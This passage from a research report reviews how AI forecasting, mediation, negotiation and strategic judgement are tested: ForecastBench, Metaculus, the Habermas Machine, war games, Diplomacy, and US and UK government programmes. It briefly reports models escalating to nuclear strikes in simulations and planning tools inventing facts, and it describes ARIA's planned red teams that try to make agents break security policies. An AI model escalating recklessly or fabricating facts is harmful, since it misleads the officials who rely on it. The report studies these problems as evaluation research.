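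The one partial check is *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and listed 23 commonly used benchmarks. Fifteen test knowledge, reading or reasoning, three test coding, two test mathematics, and two test truthfulness or social bias. Only one, SecureBio, concerns a hazard. None tests forecasting, mediation or strategic judgement, although one covers everyday social situations.

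One in 23 is far below half, but it does not refute BlueDot's claim, because the list dates from 2025 and covers only publicly named benchmarks. Companies often examine hazards through private question sets and exercises with experts, which such a list would omit. A card might also devote ten pages to one biology exercise and a single line to each of ten benchmarks of general abilities. Biology would then fill most of that card's pages, even though most of the benchmarks measured general abilities.

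A proper check would list every evaluation in several recent cards and apply a fixed rule for what counts as one evaluation. Without the rule, a company that ran the same cyber test with three harnesses could appear to have done three times as much hazard testing.

System cards also record what outside testers found. Transformer notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by CAISI. This is some evidence of how much each institute contributed to safety work on these models, but it doesn't measure total effort, because a tester who finds nothing may have worked just as hard.

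Some groups that look beyond AI's dangers also neglect coordination skills. BlueDot wants companies to add tests of beneficial abilities. It gives safety research, cyber defence, pandemic preparedness and helping people find accurate information as examples, but not forecasting or mediation.

### A search for papers on foreign policy

*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) contains the most systematic count of research. Pozniak and Sania searched for published evaluations of AI in foreign policy work such as negotiation, sanctions, crisis response and the use of force. They collected papers dated from 2018 to 22 April 2026, drawing on the main AI conferences, writing on AI governance and safety, and research close to statecraft.

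Researchers screened 79,954 records by searching titles and abstracts for terms related to AI, evaluation methods and statecraft. A language model then classified the 1,370 most promising records under fixed rules. It accepted 413 as having a relevant subject and method, but most of these concerned neighbouring fields, such as information operations or negotiation in general. It labelled 14 as evaluations of statecraft, and 12 of these, about 0.015% of the records screened, remained after the researchers checked them.

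Five of the 12 papers deal directly with real-world statecraft. They cover the safety of military decision aids, the behaviour of models and human experts in wargames, the risk that models escalate a conflict, bias about disputed territories, and how models balance national interests against ethics. Judging by these subjects, most are about what could go wrong if a government used AI. None appears to include a test of whether a model can help two sides reach an agreement.

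The other seven are what Pozniak and Sania call proxy benchmarks, mostly based on the board game Diplomacy or on games similar to the computer game Civilization. In Diplomacy, players form and break alliances to control a map of Europe. Some of the tests leave out the conversation between players. These games have clear winners, which is seldom true of real foreign policy.

The figure of 0.015% can mislead because its denominator is a large part of recent AI research, and most of those papers do not evaluate anything that could help or harm a government. The same 12 papers make up 2.9% of the 413 with a relevant subject and method. Neither percentage measures an imbalance, because Pozniak and Sania did not run a matching search for hazards. If the same method had found 15 papers on biological weapons, the two fields would look about equally neglected.

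The search could also have missed relevant work. A paper may test a model on a diplomatic task without mentioning it in the abstract, and 3,089 records had no abstract. Pozniak and Sania examined 500 records that the search had rejected and found no relevant papers. But even if those 500 were a random sample, the share of relevant papers among the rejected records could still be as high as about 0.6% (3 ÷ 500, a standard approximation for 95% confidence). The search rejected roughly 78,600 records, so it could have missed up to about 470 relevant papers.

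Pozniak and Sania's count of 12 papers omits at least one plausible candidate that they cite, a 2025 benchmark by Jensen and colleagues that uses multiple-choice questions to measure models' preferences in critical foreign policy decisions. It is not among the five direct papers they list, and it does not fit their description of the seven proxies. They also cite a 2025 benchmark by Liang and colleagues on the work of the United Nations, and the count omits that too. The two papers may have been outside the collection, or the screening may have rejected them. Adding both would raise the total by a sixth, to 14.

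Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that they could see only public research, and that governments or their suppliers may run classified evaluations. They also excluded a large competition for automated negotiators because its cases were not set in international politics, and they did not look for tests of forecasting as such. The total for all coordination skills must therefore be higher than 12.

### Common benchmarks contain few hazard questions

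A count of benchmark questions gives the opposite result from the official publications. Prandi and colleagues used a language model to compare each of the 194,955 questions in six well-known benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice lists as possible sources of risk. The table shows the most relevant capabilities.

| Capability | Questions | Share of all questions |
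|---|---|---|
| Long-term planning, forecasting or strategising | 851 | 0.44% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | 0.33% |
| Offensive cyber | 31 | 0.016% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 | 0.009% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.003% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

Planning, forecasting and strategising have 16 times as many questions as the hazard capabilities, which total 53. This is evidence against the claim that all measurement of AI favours hazards, but not against the narrower claim about official testing, because the six benchmarks are mostly academic tests of knowledge and reasoning. UK AISI's biology and chemistry sets together have more than 560 questions, over 30 times the 17 that Prandi and colleagues found.

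Their choice of benchmarks also lowered the hazard count. They listed SecureBio among the tests that companies use but did not include it in the six. They left out coding benchmarks too, which they judged to have little direct relevance to safety. Including a few dedicated biology and cyber benchmarks would have produced quite different totals.

The denominator also needs care, because one benchmark, MMLU, supplies 115,700 of the questions, or 59%. MMLU's test has only about 14,000 questions, so most of the 115,700 appear to be practice material that developers don't use to score models. Another 30% of the questions come from a benchmark on social bias. Prandi and colleagues partly correct for benchmark size by calculating the percentages within each benchmark and averaging them. Planning, forecasting and strategising then rise to about 3% and cyber stays near 0.02%, so the direction of the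 result does not change.

The 851 questions are weaker evidence about forecasting than the category's name suggests. Prandi and colleagues describe the category as complex multi-step reasoning and strategic thinking, and do not mention predicting events. Most of the questions (574) come from Big Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks that were difficult for earlier models. These questions already had fixed answers when they were written, so a model can solve them by careful deduction, without forecasting anything.

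Some of the labels will also be wrong. Prandi and colleagues compared the language model's classifications with those of human experts on 597 questions. For capabilities, 78% of the labels the model assigned were correct, and it found 76% of those the experts had assigned. That is respectable for common categories, but the comparison could hardly test how well the model recognises rare ones. If only 53 questions in 194,955 concern hazards, a sample of 597 would usually contain none.

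### What a fair count would need

A fair count would use the same search for hazardous skills and coordination skills. Someone could extend Pozniak and Sania's method to biological, cyber and autonomy tests, and widen their search from foreign policy to forecasting and mediation in any setting. Each study would also need to be labelled by purpose. Otherwise, a study of whether models escalate wars would count as the same kind of evidence as a study of whether they can help end one.

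The choice of what to count affects the totals as much as the search does. One workable unit is a round of testing, in which one skill is tested on one model at one time. For each round, researchers would record the human baseline, elicitation, model access and publication. Recording staff days would also help, because otherwise a week of testing with ten biologists would count the same as an afternoon with an automated quiz.

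Researchers can also estimate how many studies a count has missed if two teams compile their lists independently. Suppose one team finds 12 studies, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's studies. If it has also found about half of all the studies that exist, the total is about 20. The two lists contain 16 different studies, so about four would still be missing. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same obscure papers.

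Any search of this kind would miss classified work and private company tests. Governments could narrow that gap without revealing test questions. CAISI could state how many of its 40 or more evaluations covered cyber, biology, autonomy or anything else, and UK AISI could publish its staff days by the same categories. Any zero for forecasting or mediation would then be an official figure, whereas outsiders now have to infer it from the absence of a chart or a post.

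## Independent tests of forecasting, mediation and strategic judgement

Universities, non-profits and companies publish scores for coordination skills. They test forecasting most, on two leaderboards that take new entries throughout the year. They have run only a handful of experiments on mediation. Much of the work on strategic judgement measures how aggressive a model is, which is weak evidence of whether its advice is good.

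### Scoring forecasts before anyone knows the answer

The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster can expect the best (lowest) average by reporting what she believes. Suppose she thinks an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives her an expected score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Reporting 100% to sound decisive gives 0.30, and hedging at 50% gives 0.25.

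Testers also have to use questions whose answers aren't in a model's training data. Older tests used past events that happened after that data ended. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023, which is a fair question for a model whose data end in 2022. But the next model's training data will include the answer, and developers' stated end dates are sometimes wrong.

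A search tool can also return an article published after the event. In 2024, one group claimed that its system had narrowly beaten a human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), the system won only after a statistical correction that was not applied to the crowd, and an informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result.

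The two main forecasting tests avoid this problem by asking about events that have not happened yet. No training data can contain the outcomes, and nobody can adjust a prompt to fit them, so every question is automatically held back for the final run.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs ForecastBench. In the design that Karger and colleagues describe, the institute releases 1,000 questions every second Sunday and gives AI teams 24 hours to answer. Software generates the "dataset" questions from published statistics, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Teams answer each of these with separate probabilities for eight dates between a week and ten years ahead. The "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people have already produced a probability.

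The institute tests a standard set of models itself, which makes scores easier to compare over time. It also lets outsiders enter systems with search tools, extra training or several models working together. The leading system in July 2026, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Outside teams therefore do much of the elicitation, though no developer has to enter its newest model. A three-year grant from Open Philanthropy paid for the benchmark's upkeep, according to *ForecastBench* (2024), an earlier version of the paper.

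The human baseline dates from 2024, when members of the public and superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting competitions, answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters clearly beat the best model of that time, which was only about as accurate as the public. By October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of about 68% on every question would score 0.101, and one who gave it about 72% would score 0.081, so the remaining gap was small.

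In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the direction tested, about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value does not prove equal accuracy, since a test with too few questions can also miss a real difference. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

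AI systems caught up with superforecasters sooner on dataset questions than on market questions. They matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and by July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only those questions. On market questions, the superforecasters still led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 in April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). (On ForecastBench's current scale, a perfect forecaster gets 100% and an uninformed guess gets 50%, according to Epoch AI.) By July, Cassi's system had moved ahead of the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions too.

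### How much the parity claim can bear

The superforecasters have not answered new questions for ForecastBench since 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's. Testers can make such estimates if some models have answered both old and new questions. If those models do worse on the new set, the new questions are probably harder, and the testers can adjust the human score to match. The institute acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

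Good Judgment, a superforecasting company, objects to the baseline's age and also to how it was produced. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update theirs. These differences would make the human score too low. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it cites randomised trials in which teams forecast better than individuals.

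Copying is also a problem. Some entrants see the market's probability on market questions, and the forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated 0.994 with the probabilities it saw. A model that repeats the market's probability will look like a skilled forecaster as long as the market is accurate. Under ForecastBench's original design, it would have scored well even before the event, because the institute compared forecasts on open market questions with the latest crowd forecast.

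*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard on 11 August with a strategy of copying the market price. On resolved market questions, 442 of them did worse than they would have by copying. None did reliably better once Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons, which is necessary because 527 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 26 successes by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price.

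The author is pseudonymous and the leaderboard changes nightly, so the exact counts may not last. But if the best humans and the best AI system both score about as well as the market price, the market questions can hardly show which has better independent judgement. Copying is less of a problem for dataset questions, which have no market price. Those questions favour a forecaster who can look up a lot of data quickly, as the institute also says, so they are better evidence of research ability than of judgement about unusual events.

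### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a company that runs a public forecasting website, has compared bots with people since 2024. In February 2026 it brought this work together under the name FutureEval (Metaculus, 2026). FutureEval has a leaderboard of models that all receive the same prompt, and tournaments in which developers enter their own bots. The main tournament runs every four months and has a $50,000 prize pool, and a smaller one runs every two weeks (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). AI companies donate model credits to entrants.

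The human baseline is a team of Pro Forecasters whom Metaculus selects for their past accuracy and clear explanations. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten of them answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, conditions much closer to normal expert practice than those of the 2024 baseline for ForecastBench. The bots had only the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

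Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares them with the Pros' combined forecast. It chooses the bots by their results on other questions, so a few lucky answers against the Pros cannot get a bot onto the team. The score for a yes-or-no event that happens is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability). If the bots give the event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 80%, the bots score about −29. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

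The table gives the average for each season in which bots were compared with Pros. The last column converts that average into the probability the bots would have given to a single event that happened, if the Pros had given it 70%.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 64% |
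| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 69% |

The bots appeared to be falling further behind the Pros until mid-2025, and then nearly caught up. The spring result in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* is not statistically significant (p = 0.247), so it does not establish that the Pros were still ahead. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger (Metaculus, 2026). Nine of the ten Pros individually finished above every bot. Individual rankings depend more on luck than the team result does, but someone choosing between a typical Pro and the best bot might still have preferred the Pro.

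The tournament also shows how much work now goes into elicitation. Metaculus runs 65 of its own bots with the same prompt of about 30 lines, and each bot combines five forecasts. A simple bot of this kind won the tournament in early 2025, but in spring 2026 the best one came 18th out of 173, behind bots with more elaborate harnesses.

The gap between simple and elaborate bots helps explain some conflicting predictions. In February 2026 Metaculus projected that AI would overtake the Pros in mid-2027, but it based that projection on models with the fixed prompt. A team of the best bots achieved the near-parity result that spring.

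### The first AI win in a Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won for the first time the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a competition open to people and bots. AI systems also took second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

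The winner, Jeffrey Liang, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, and beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. A government institute could evidently afford to enter a strong forecasting system, at least for questions of this length.

The Cup is weaker evidence about the best human forecasters than the Pro comparison, because anyone can enter and the participants are not necessarily the world's strongest. Competitors also earn more points if they are close to the right answer for longer, which favours bots that can check the news at any hour over people who have to work. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. But before the win, Preseen's system had already finished third in the spring Cup.

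### Questions that the forecasting tests leave out

Officials often need a different kind of forecast from the ones in these tests. A foreign ministry might want to know whether a neighbour will return to talks if sanctions are lifted, and whether it will if they stay. Only one of those policies will happen, so nobody can observe the outcome of the other.

AI systems may be worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse when it tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected the skill to improve gradually, thought that AI still trailed the top superforecasters, and were preparing a benchmark.

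Even a good answer to a conditional question can mislead a ministry about cause and effect. For example, sanctions might tend to end when a conflict is already calming down, and talks might resume for the same reason rather than because the sanctions ended. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows. The game allows exact comparisons of cause and effect, but researchers will have to check how far the findings apply to diplomacy.

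Long-range forecasts have had even less testing. A Cup lasts about four months, and ForecastBench's questions with ten-year horizons cannot be scored until the 2030s. The high scores of 2026 are therefore good evidence that AI can forecast ordinary events over weeks and months, but much weaker evidence about questions with the longest-lasting consequences.

### The Habermas Machine

Mediation has nothing comparable to these leaderboards. The best-known experiments tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine on more than 5,700 people in the UK. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, Science, 2024) describes them.

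The procedure begins with each member of a small group writing an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts several statements that the group might agree on. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these rankings to pick a winner. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised one.

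For comparison, a human participant acted as mediator and wrote a statement from the same opinions. Group members preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. After the process, agreement among members rose by about eight percentage points. The main findings also held in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members resembled the UK population.

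People preferred the system's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time, which is a modest win. The human mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive to write well but no professional training, so the result cannot show that the system matches a skilled mediator.

The experiment measures quality, but the measure depends on what participants liked. As the housing example in the first section showed, a vague statement can please both camps without settling anything. The high ratings for clarity and information make it less likely that vagueness explains the results here. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found that the revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms while reflecting the majority view. But the participants had no money, land or safety at stake, and a statement that five strangers endorse may lose support once people have to decide who pays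 for it.

Google DeepMind put far more effort into elicitation than writing a good prompt, training the system specifically for this task using people's ratings. However, the underlying language model, Chinchilla, dates from 2022. The company does not appear to have repeated the comparison on newer models, so it doesn't show whether AI mediation has improved since.

### Later experiments on agreement and negotiation

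De, Bakker and colleagues tested a related skill in *Supernotes* (2025). On the social network X, users can propose notes that correct a misleading post, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Most proposed notes are never displayed. The researchers used a language model to combine existing notes into new ones, and a second model, trained on past ratings, to choose the version most likely to appeal to people who usually disagree.

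Participants then compared these notes with the best human-written note on each of 100 posts and preferred the AI's version about three-quarters of the time. The margin was larger than the Habermas Machine's, but the task was easier in one important way, because readers were judging a short factual correction and did not have to give anything up.

Negotiation is further from mediation, since a negotiator works for one side. *Advancing AI negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with one another well over 100,000 times. Warm agents generally did better, while dominant ones were good at securing a larger share for themselves. The design makes it easy to test many strategies, and the scores measure the quality of the deals. But no people negotiated the same cases, so the competition cannot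 show how the agents compare with a trade official.

Mediators also do work that none of these experiments includes. A mediator in a real conflict might meet the parties separately for weeks, decide which concession to ask for first and keep the talks going after an insult. Pozniak and Sania argue that how parties reach an agreement often matters as much as its terms, and that simulations rarely address whether the terms last. An experiment could measure this by following a few hundred small disputes for six months, though it would cost much more than collecting ratings in an afternoon.

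### Why strategic judgement is hard to score

Pozniak and Sania identify three obstacles to testing AI on foreign policy. A government has far more possible moves than a player in a board game, and can sometimes change the rules. It also cannot see its rivals' true aims, which they may disguise. And it has several goals at once, such as security, trade and winning the next election, so deciding what counts as success is partly political.

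Researchers have often dealt with these obstacles by measuring what models tend to recommend, since it is much easier to count how often a model recommends force than to establish whether force was the right recommendation.

Jensen and colleagues, mostly from CSIS, used the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark to test seven models on 400 expert-written multiple-choice scenarios about escalation, intervention, international cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend more restraint to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

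A diplomat would want to know about such biases before using a model. But the benchmark has no correct answers and no human baseline, so escalating less is not evidence of better judgement. If a government faces an invasion, the most peaceful option could be the worst one. CSIS later tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on the benchmark, and others can reuse it on newer models, but it has no regular schedule like ForecastBench's.

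### War games and Diplomacy

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight simulated nations. The same model controlled all eight in each run, choosing daily actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored each action for severity. All five models showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The study measures the models' tendency to escalate, and no human teams played the same game.

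In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran a war game with 214 national security experts about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed significantly in particular actions and strategies.

This is a valuable human baseline, but it measures only how closely a model's decisions resemble the experts'. A model that copied every expert decision would match perfectly, even where the experts were mistaken. When a model's decision differs from theirs, the game provides no way to tell whether it was reckless or reflected something they missed. The models were also from 2023 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to how current systems would behave.

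The board game Diplomacy comes closer to measuring quality because it has a winner. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues released an open harness that lets almost any language model play the full game, including the negotiations between players. They improved the written description of the board until a fairly small model could finish a match without special training. Larger models generally played better. Anyone can run the harness on a new model, which makes it the easiest of the strategic tests to repeat.

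The Diplomacy benchmark compares models mainly with one another. Cicero, an earlier system from Meta, played against people in an online league and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, but it took years of specialised research to build. Skill at the game is also an imperfect measure of coordination skill, because a player can profit from betraying an ally at the right moment, while a government that did so would still have to deal with that neighbour the next year.

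Pozniak and Sania suggest testing smaller pieces of a diplomat's work. A model might review a draft treaty, and experts could check whether it found each obligation and cited the right clause. If the model listed policy options, they could check whether the list included legal and less escalatory alternatives. Testers would compare people alone, the model alone and people working with the model. These tests would not assess the final choice between options, but they could reveal strengths and weaknesses without requiring one right answer for every crisis.

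### How close the tests come to official practice

Forecasting comes closest to meeting the first section's conditions for comparable testing, because forecasts can be scored against what happens. Neither leaderboard meets all of the conditions. ForecastBench tests new models more regularly, while Metaculus has the better human baseline because its experts, called Pros, work on the same questions in the same season as the bots. However, Metaculus' published series has no Pro result for autumn 2025. A programme that combined ForecastBench's schedule with Metaculus' Pros would meet most of the conditions.

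The weakest point of all these tests is access to systems before release. A developer that wants publicity can enter an unreleased system in a forecasting competition, but neither organiser appears to have an agreement guaranteeing access. The test of the Habermas Machine had the fullest access because the machine's developer ran it, but this also meant that no outsider chose when to repeat it.

| Test | Repeated on new models | Human baseline | Elicitation | Access before release | Results as a series | What it measures |
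|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Yes, every two weeks | Partly: superforecasters, but from 2024 | Strong, mostly by entrants | No guarantee | Yes | Quality: accuracy |
| Metaculus tournaments | Yes, three times a year | Yes: current Pros, though not every season | Strong, mostly by entrants | No guarantee | Yes | Quality: accuracy |
| Habermas Machine | No | Partly: participants, not professionals | Strong: trained for the task | Yes, as the developer's own system | No | Quality, as participants judge it |
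| Supernotes | No | Partly: best existing notes by users | Strong for this task | No | No | Quality, as readers judge it |
| AI negotiation competition | Not regularly | No | Moderate: entrants wrote prompts | No | No | Quality of deals |
| CSIS benchmark | Occasionally | No | Little | No | No | Tendency: escalation and bias |
| Escalation war game | No | No | Little | No | No | Tendency: escalation |
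| War game with experts | No | Yes: 214 experts | Little | No | No | Resemblance to experts |
| Diplomacy harness | Possible for anyone, no schedule | No | Moderate: improved game description | No | No | Quality of play, partly through betrayal |

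## Government programmes that have tested these skills

The superforecasters who serve as ForecastBench's human baseline got that name in a tournament paid for by the US government. Research agencies in the United States and Britain have since funded negotiating agents, trials of military planning software and large experiments on persuasion. Governments have therefore measured some coordination skills, but these programmes differ in whether they tested AI, whether they rewarded cooperation or an advantage over an opponent, and whether anyone repeats them on new models.

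### IARPA's forecasting tournaments

The intelligence research agency IARPA launched its Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE) in 2010 to make intelligence forecasts more accurate and timely. It ran four tournaments between 2011 and 2015, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. In September 2011, for example, the organisers asked who would be inaugurated as president of Russia the following year. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* lists five lead contractors, including the University of California, Berkeley, and George Mason University.

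The five teams recruited thousands of people, who answered about 100 questions a year. Every day each team sent its combined forecasts to an independent evaluator, who scored them against what happened. IARPA wanted the teams to beat the simple average of a separate group's forecasts by more than 50%. After two years one team, the Good Judgment Project, had beaten that benchmark by about 70%, according to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study. If that means its Brier score, a measure of forecast error, was 70% lower, the team would have scored 0.06 when the benchmark scored 0.20.

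The winning team gave more weight to forecasters with good records, then moved the combined forecast further from 50%, in some cases from 70% to 90%. This second adjustment makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If ten people each arrive at 70% for partly different reasons, their combined evidence supports a higher figure. The team also wrote a one-hour online class that improved individual accuracy by about 10%.

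ACE tested only people, but its successor, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC), combined them with machines. IARPA announced the HFC in August 2017, with questions on elections, conflicts between states, disease outbreaks and economic indicators (IARPA, 2017). *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (Beger and Ward, 2018) describes the 2018 trial, in which volunteers, paid online workers and an automated statistical model all forecast more than 150 questions. One competing system, SAGE, showed its users a machine forecast as a starting point, then merged human and machine forecasts according to their assessed skill and corrected for overconfidence. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports results from 1,085 users and 398 questions.

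IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) ended in May 2020 after nearly three years. On its programme page, IARPA reports a 10% gain in accuracy over a human-only baseline and names MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, as the testing partner. IARPA's pages do not give a budget for either programme.

Together, ACE and HFC gave the US government about seven years of scored forecasting. IARPA showed that a state can write questions with clear answers, have an outsider score the forecasts and keep a control group. It also released the Good Judgment Project's data, including millions of forecasts, to the public, as Intelligence Community News reported in *IARPA publishes data from Good Judgment project*. A prize contest hosted by HeroX let outsiders compete on largely the same questions as HFC. ACE's stated aims included conditional probabilities, which current forecasting tests mostly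 leave out.

The main difficulty was recruiting and keeping enough forecasters, which four of the five ACE teams struggled to do because the work took about an hour a week. Intelligence analysts were also reluctant to give numbers that somebody could later mark as wrong, though anonymity helped. Testing an AI model avoids both problems, except that the human baseline still needs volunteers or paid experts.

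Neither programme provides evidence of how well current AI can forecast. HFC finished two and a half years before ChatGPT's release, and its machines were mostly statistical models that extended past trends. An agency could reuse the method to score this year's models, but it would have to write new questions and recruit a new human group.

### DARPA's negotiating agents

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, came closer to mediation with a project called Stabilizing Hostilities through Arbitration and Diplomatic Engagement (SHADE). In October 2021 it invited research on agents that negotiate with several parties at once, with awards of up to $1 million each over two phases. A related support order to the University of Maryland grew from $1.09 million to $1.65 million, and its end date moved from June 2023 to December 2024, according to HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts.

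The University of Maryland's *ALLAN* describes how the university's team and its partners used the board game Diplomacy as a test bed. They worked on agents that negotiate in ordinary language and on collections of online conversations in which people had labelled the deceptions. The project page gives no final result and does not compare the agents with professional diplomats.

SHADE was only partly about cooperation, despite the word "arbitration" in its name. DARPA's *SHADE* (2021), the notice inviting proposals, says the research should improve "strategic decision-making, collaboration, and deception". Betraying allies is also part of winning the game SHADE used, as TACC, a Texas supercomputing centre, explains.

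Some of the work would still be useful to a mediator. If she can tell that one side's promise to withdraw troops is empty, she can ask for inspections before the other side gives anything up. A test of that skill would score a model on how well it detects broken promises, not on how many provinces it captured. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) cites SHADE as a sign that the game could help develop AI assistants for high-stakes settings.

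A US Air Force research project with MIT has the more cooperative aim of developing agents that resolve disputes and reach diplomatic solutions even when their goals differ, according to the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *Agents for Conflict Resolution and Diplomacy*. The project studies how to build such agents and how collaboration emerges among them. It is not a regular test of whether commercial models can help two human parties settle.

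### The Air Force's planning experiments

The Air Force has also compared machine and human plans in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the third, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, AI tools and military professionals devised courses of action for a complex scenario involving several services. A course of action might specify which aircraft to send, by what route and with how much fuel.

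The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's plans. The tools could produce a plan in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes.

That gap is large, but the comparison favours the machines in two ways. It compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, and it would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average team, or the best with the best. Air Force training also does not usually cover this kind of scenario, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes. The professionals might have done better in a more familiar scenario.

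In the previous experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems within an hour, or about 300 per problem. The tools were about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. A commander can't read 300 plans, so much of the value depends on how well a person or another tool chooses among them. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* is more cautious than the Air Force's press release and includes cases where the tools made things up.

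DASH tests one part of strategic judgement, the ability to generate workable options under constraints. Unlike most strategic tests, it compares the quality of the results with that of trained people's work. Its purpose is to gain an advantage over an opponent. The officer who leads the DASH team praised the tools for letting commanders carry out several "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, at once. The defence minister in the first section, whose neighbour has put its forces on alert, could learn from a test like this whether her three options are feasible, but not how the neighbour is likely to react to each or whether one of them would start a war.

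### ARIA's bargaining agents

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is preparing the closest thing to a standing government test of negotiation. Its £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme funds tools and research that would let AI agents coordinate, negotiate and check on one another on behalf of the people they represent. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes one early pilot, a study of whether agents that don't trust each other can write contracts and keep to them.

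ARIA plans to test the results in an "Arena", for which it set aside about £10 million over three years. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) describes two kinds of test: benchmarks, in which one agent works alone on a fixed task, and challenges, in which several agents interact live. Each agent in a challenge has a task to complete and a security policy to follow, such as keeping certain data secret. Red teams take part only to make the others break their policies.

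Each agent would get separate scores for usefulness and security, because either is easy to achieve alone. For example, an agent that refused to talk to anyone would leak no secrets but would also get nothing done. Organisers would record the standings every quarter and eventually publish results and transcripts. They tentatively planned £250,000 in prizes per quarter and £1 million for each season's winner.

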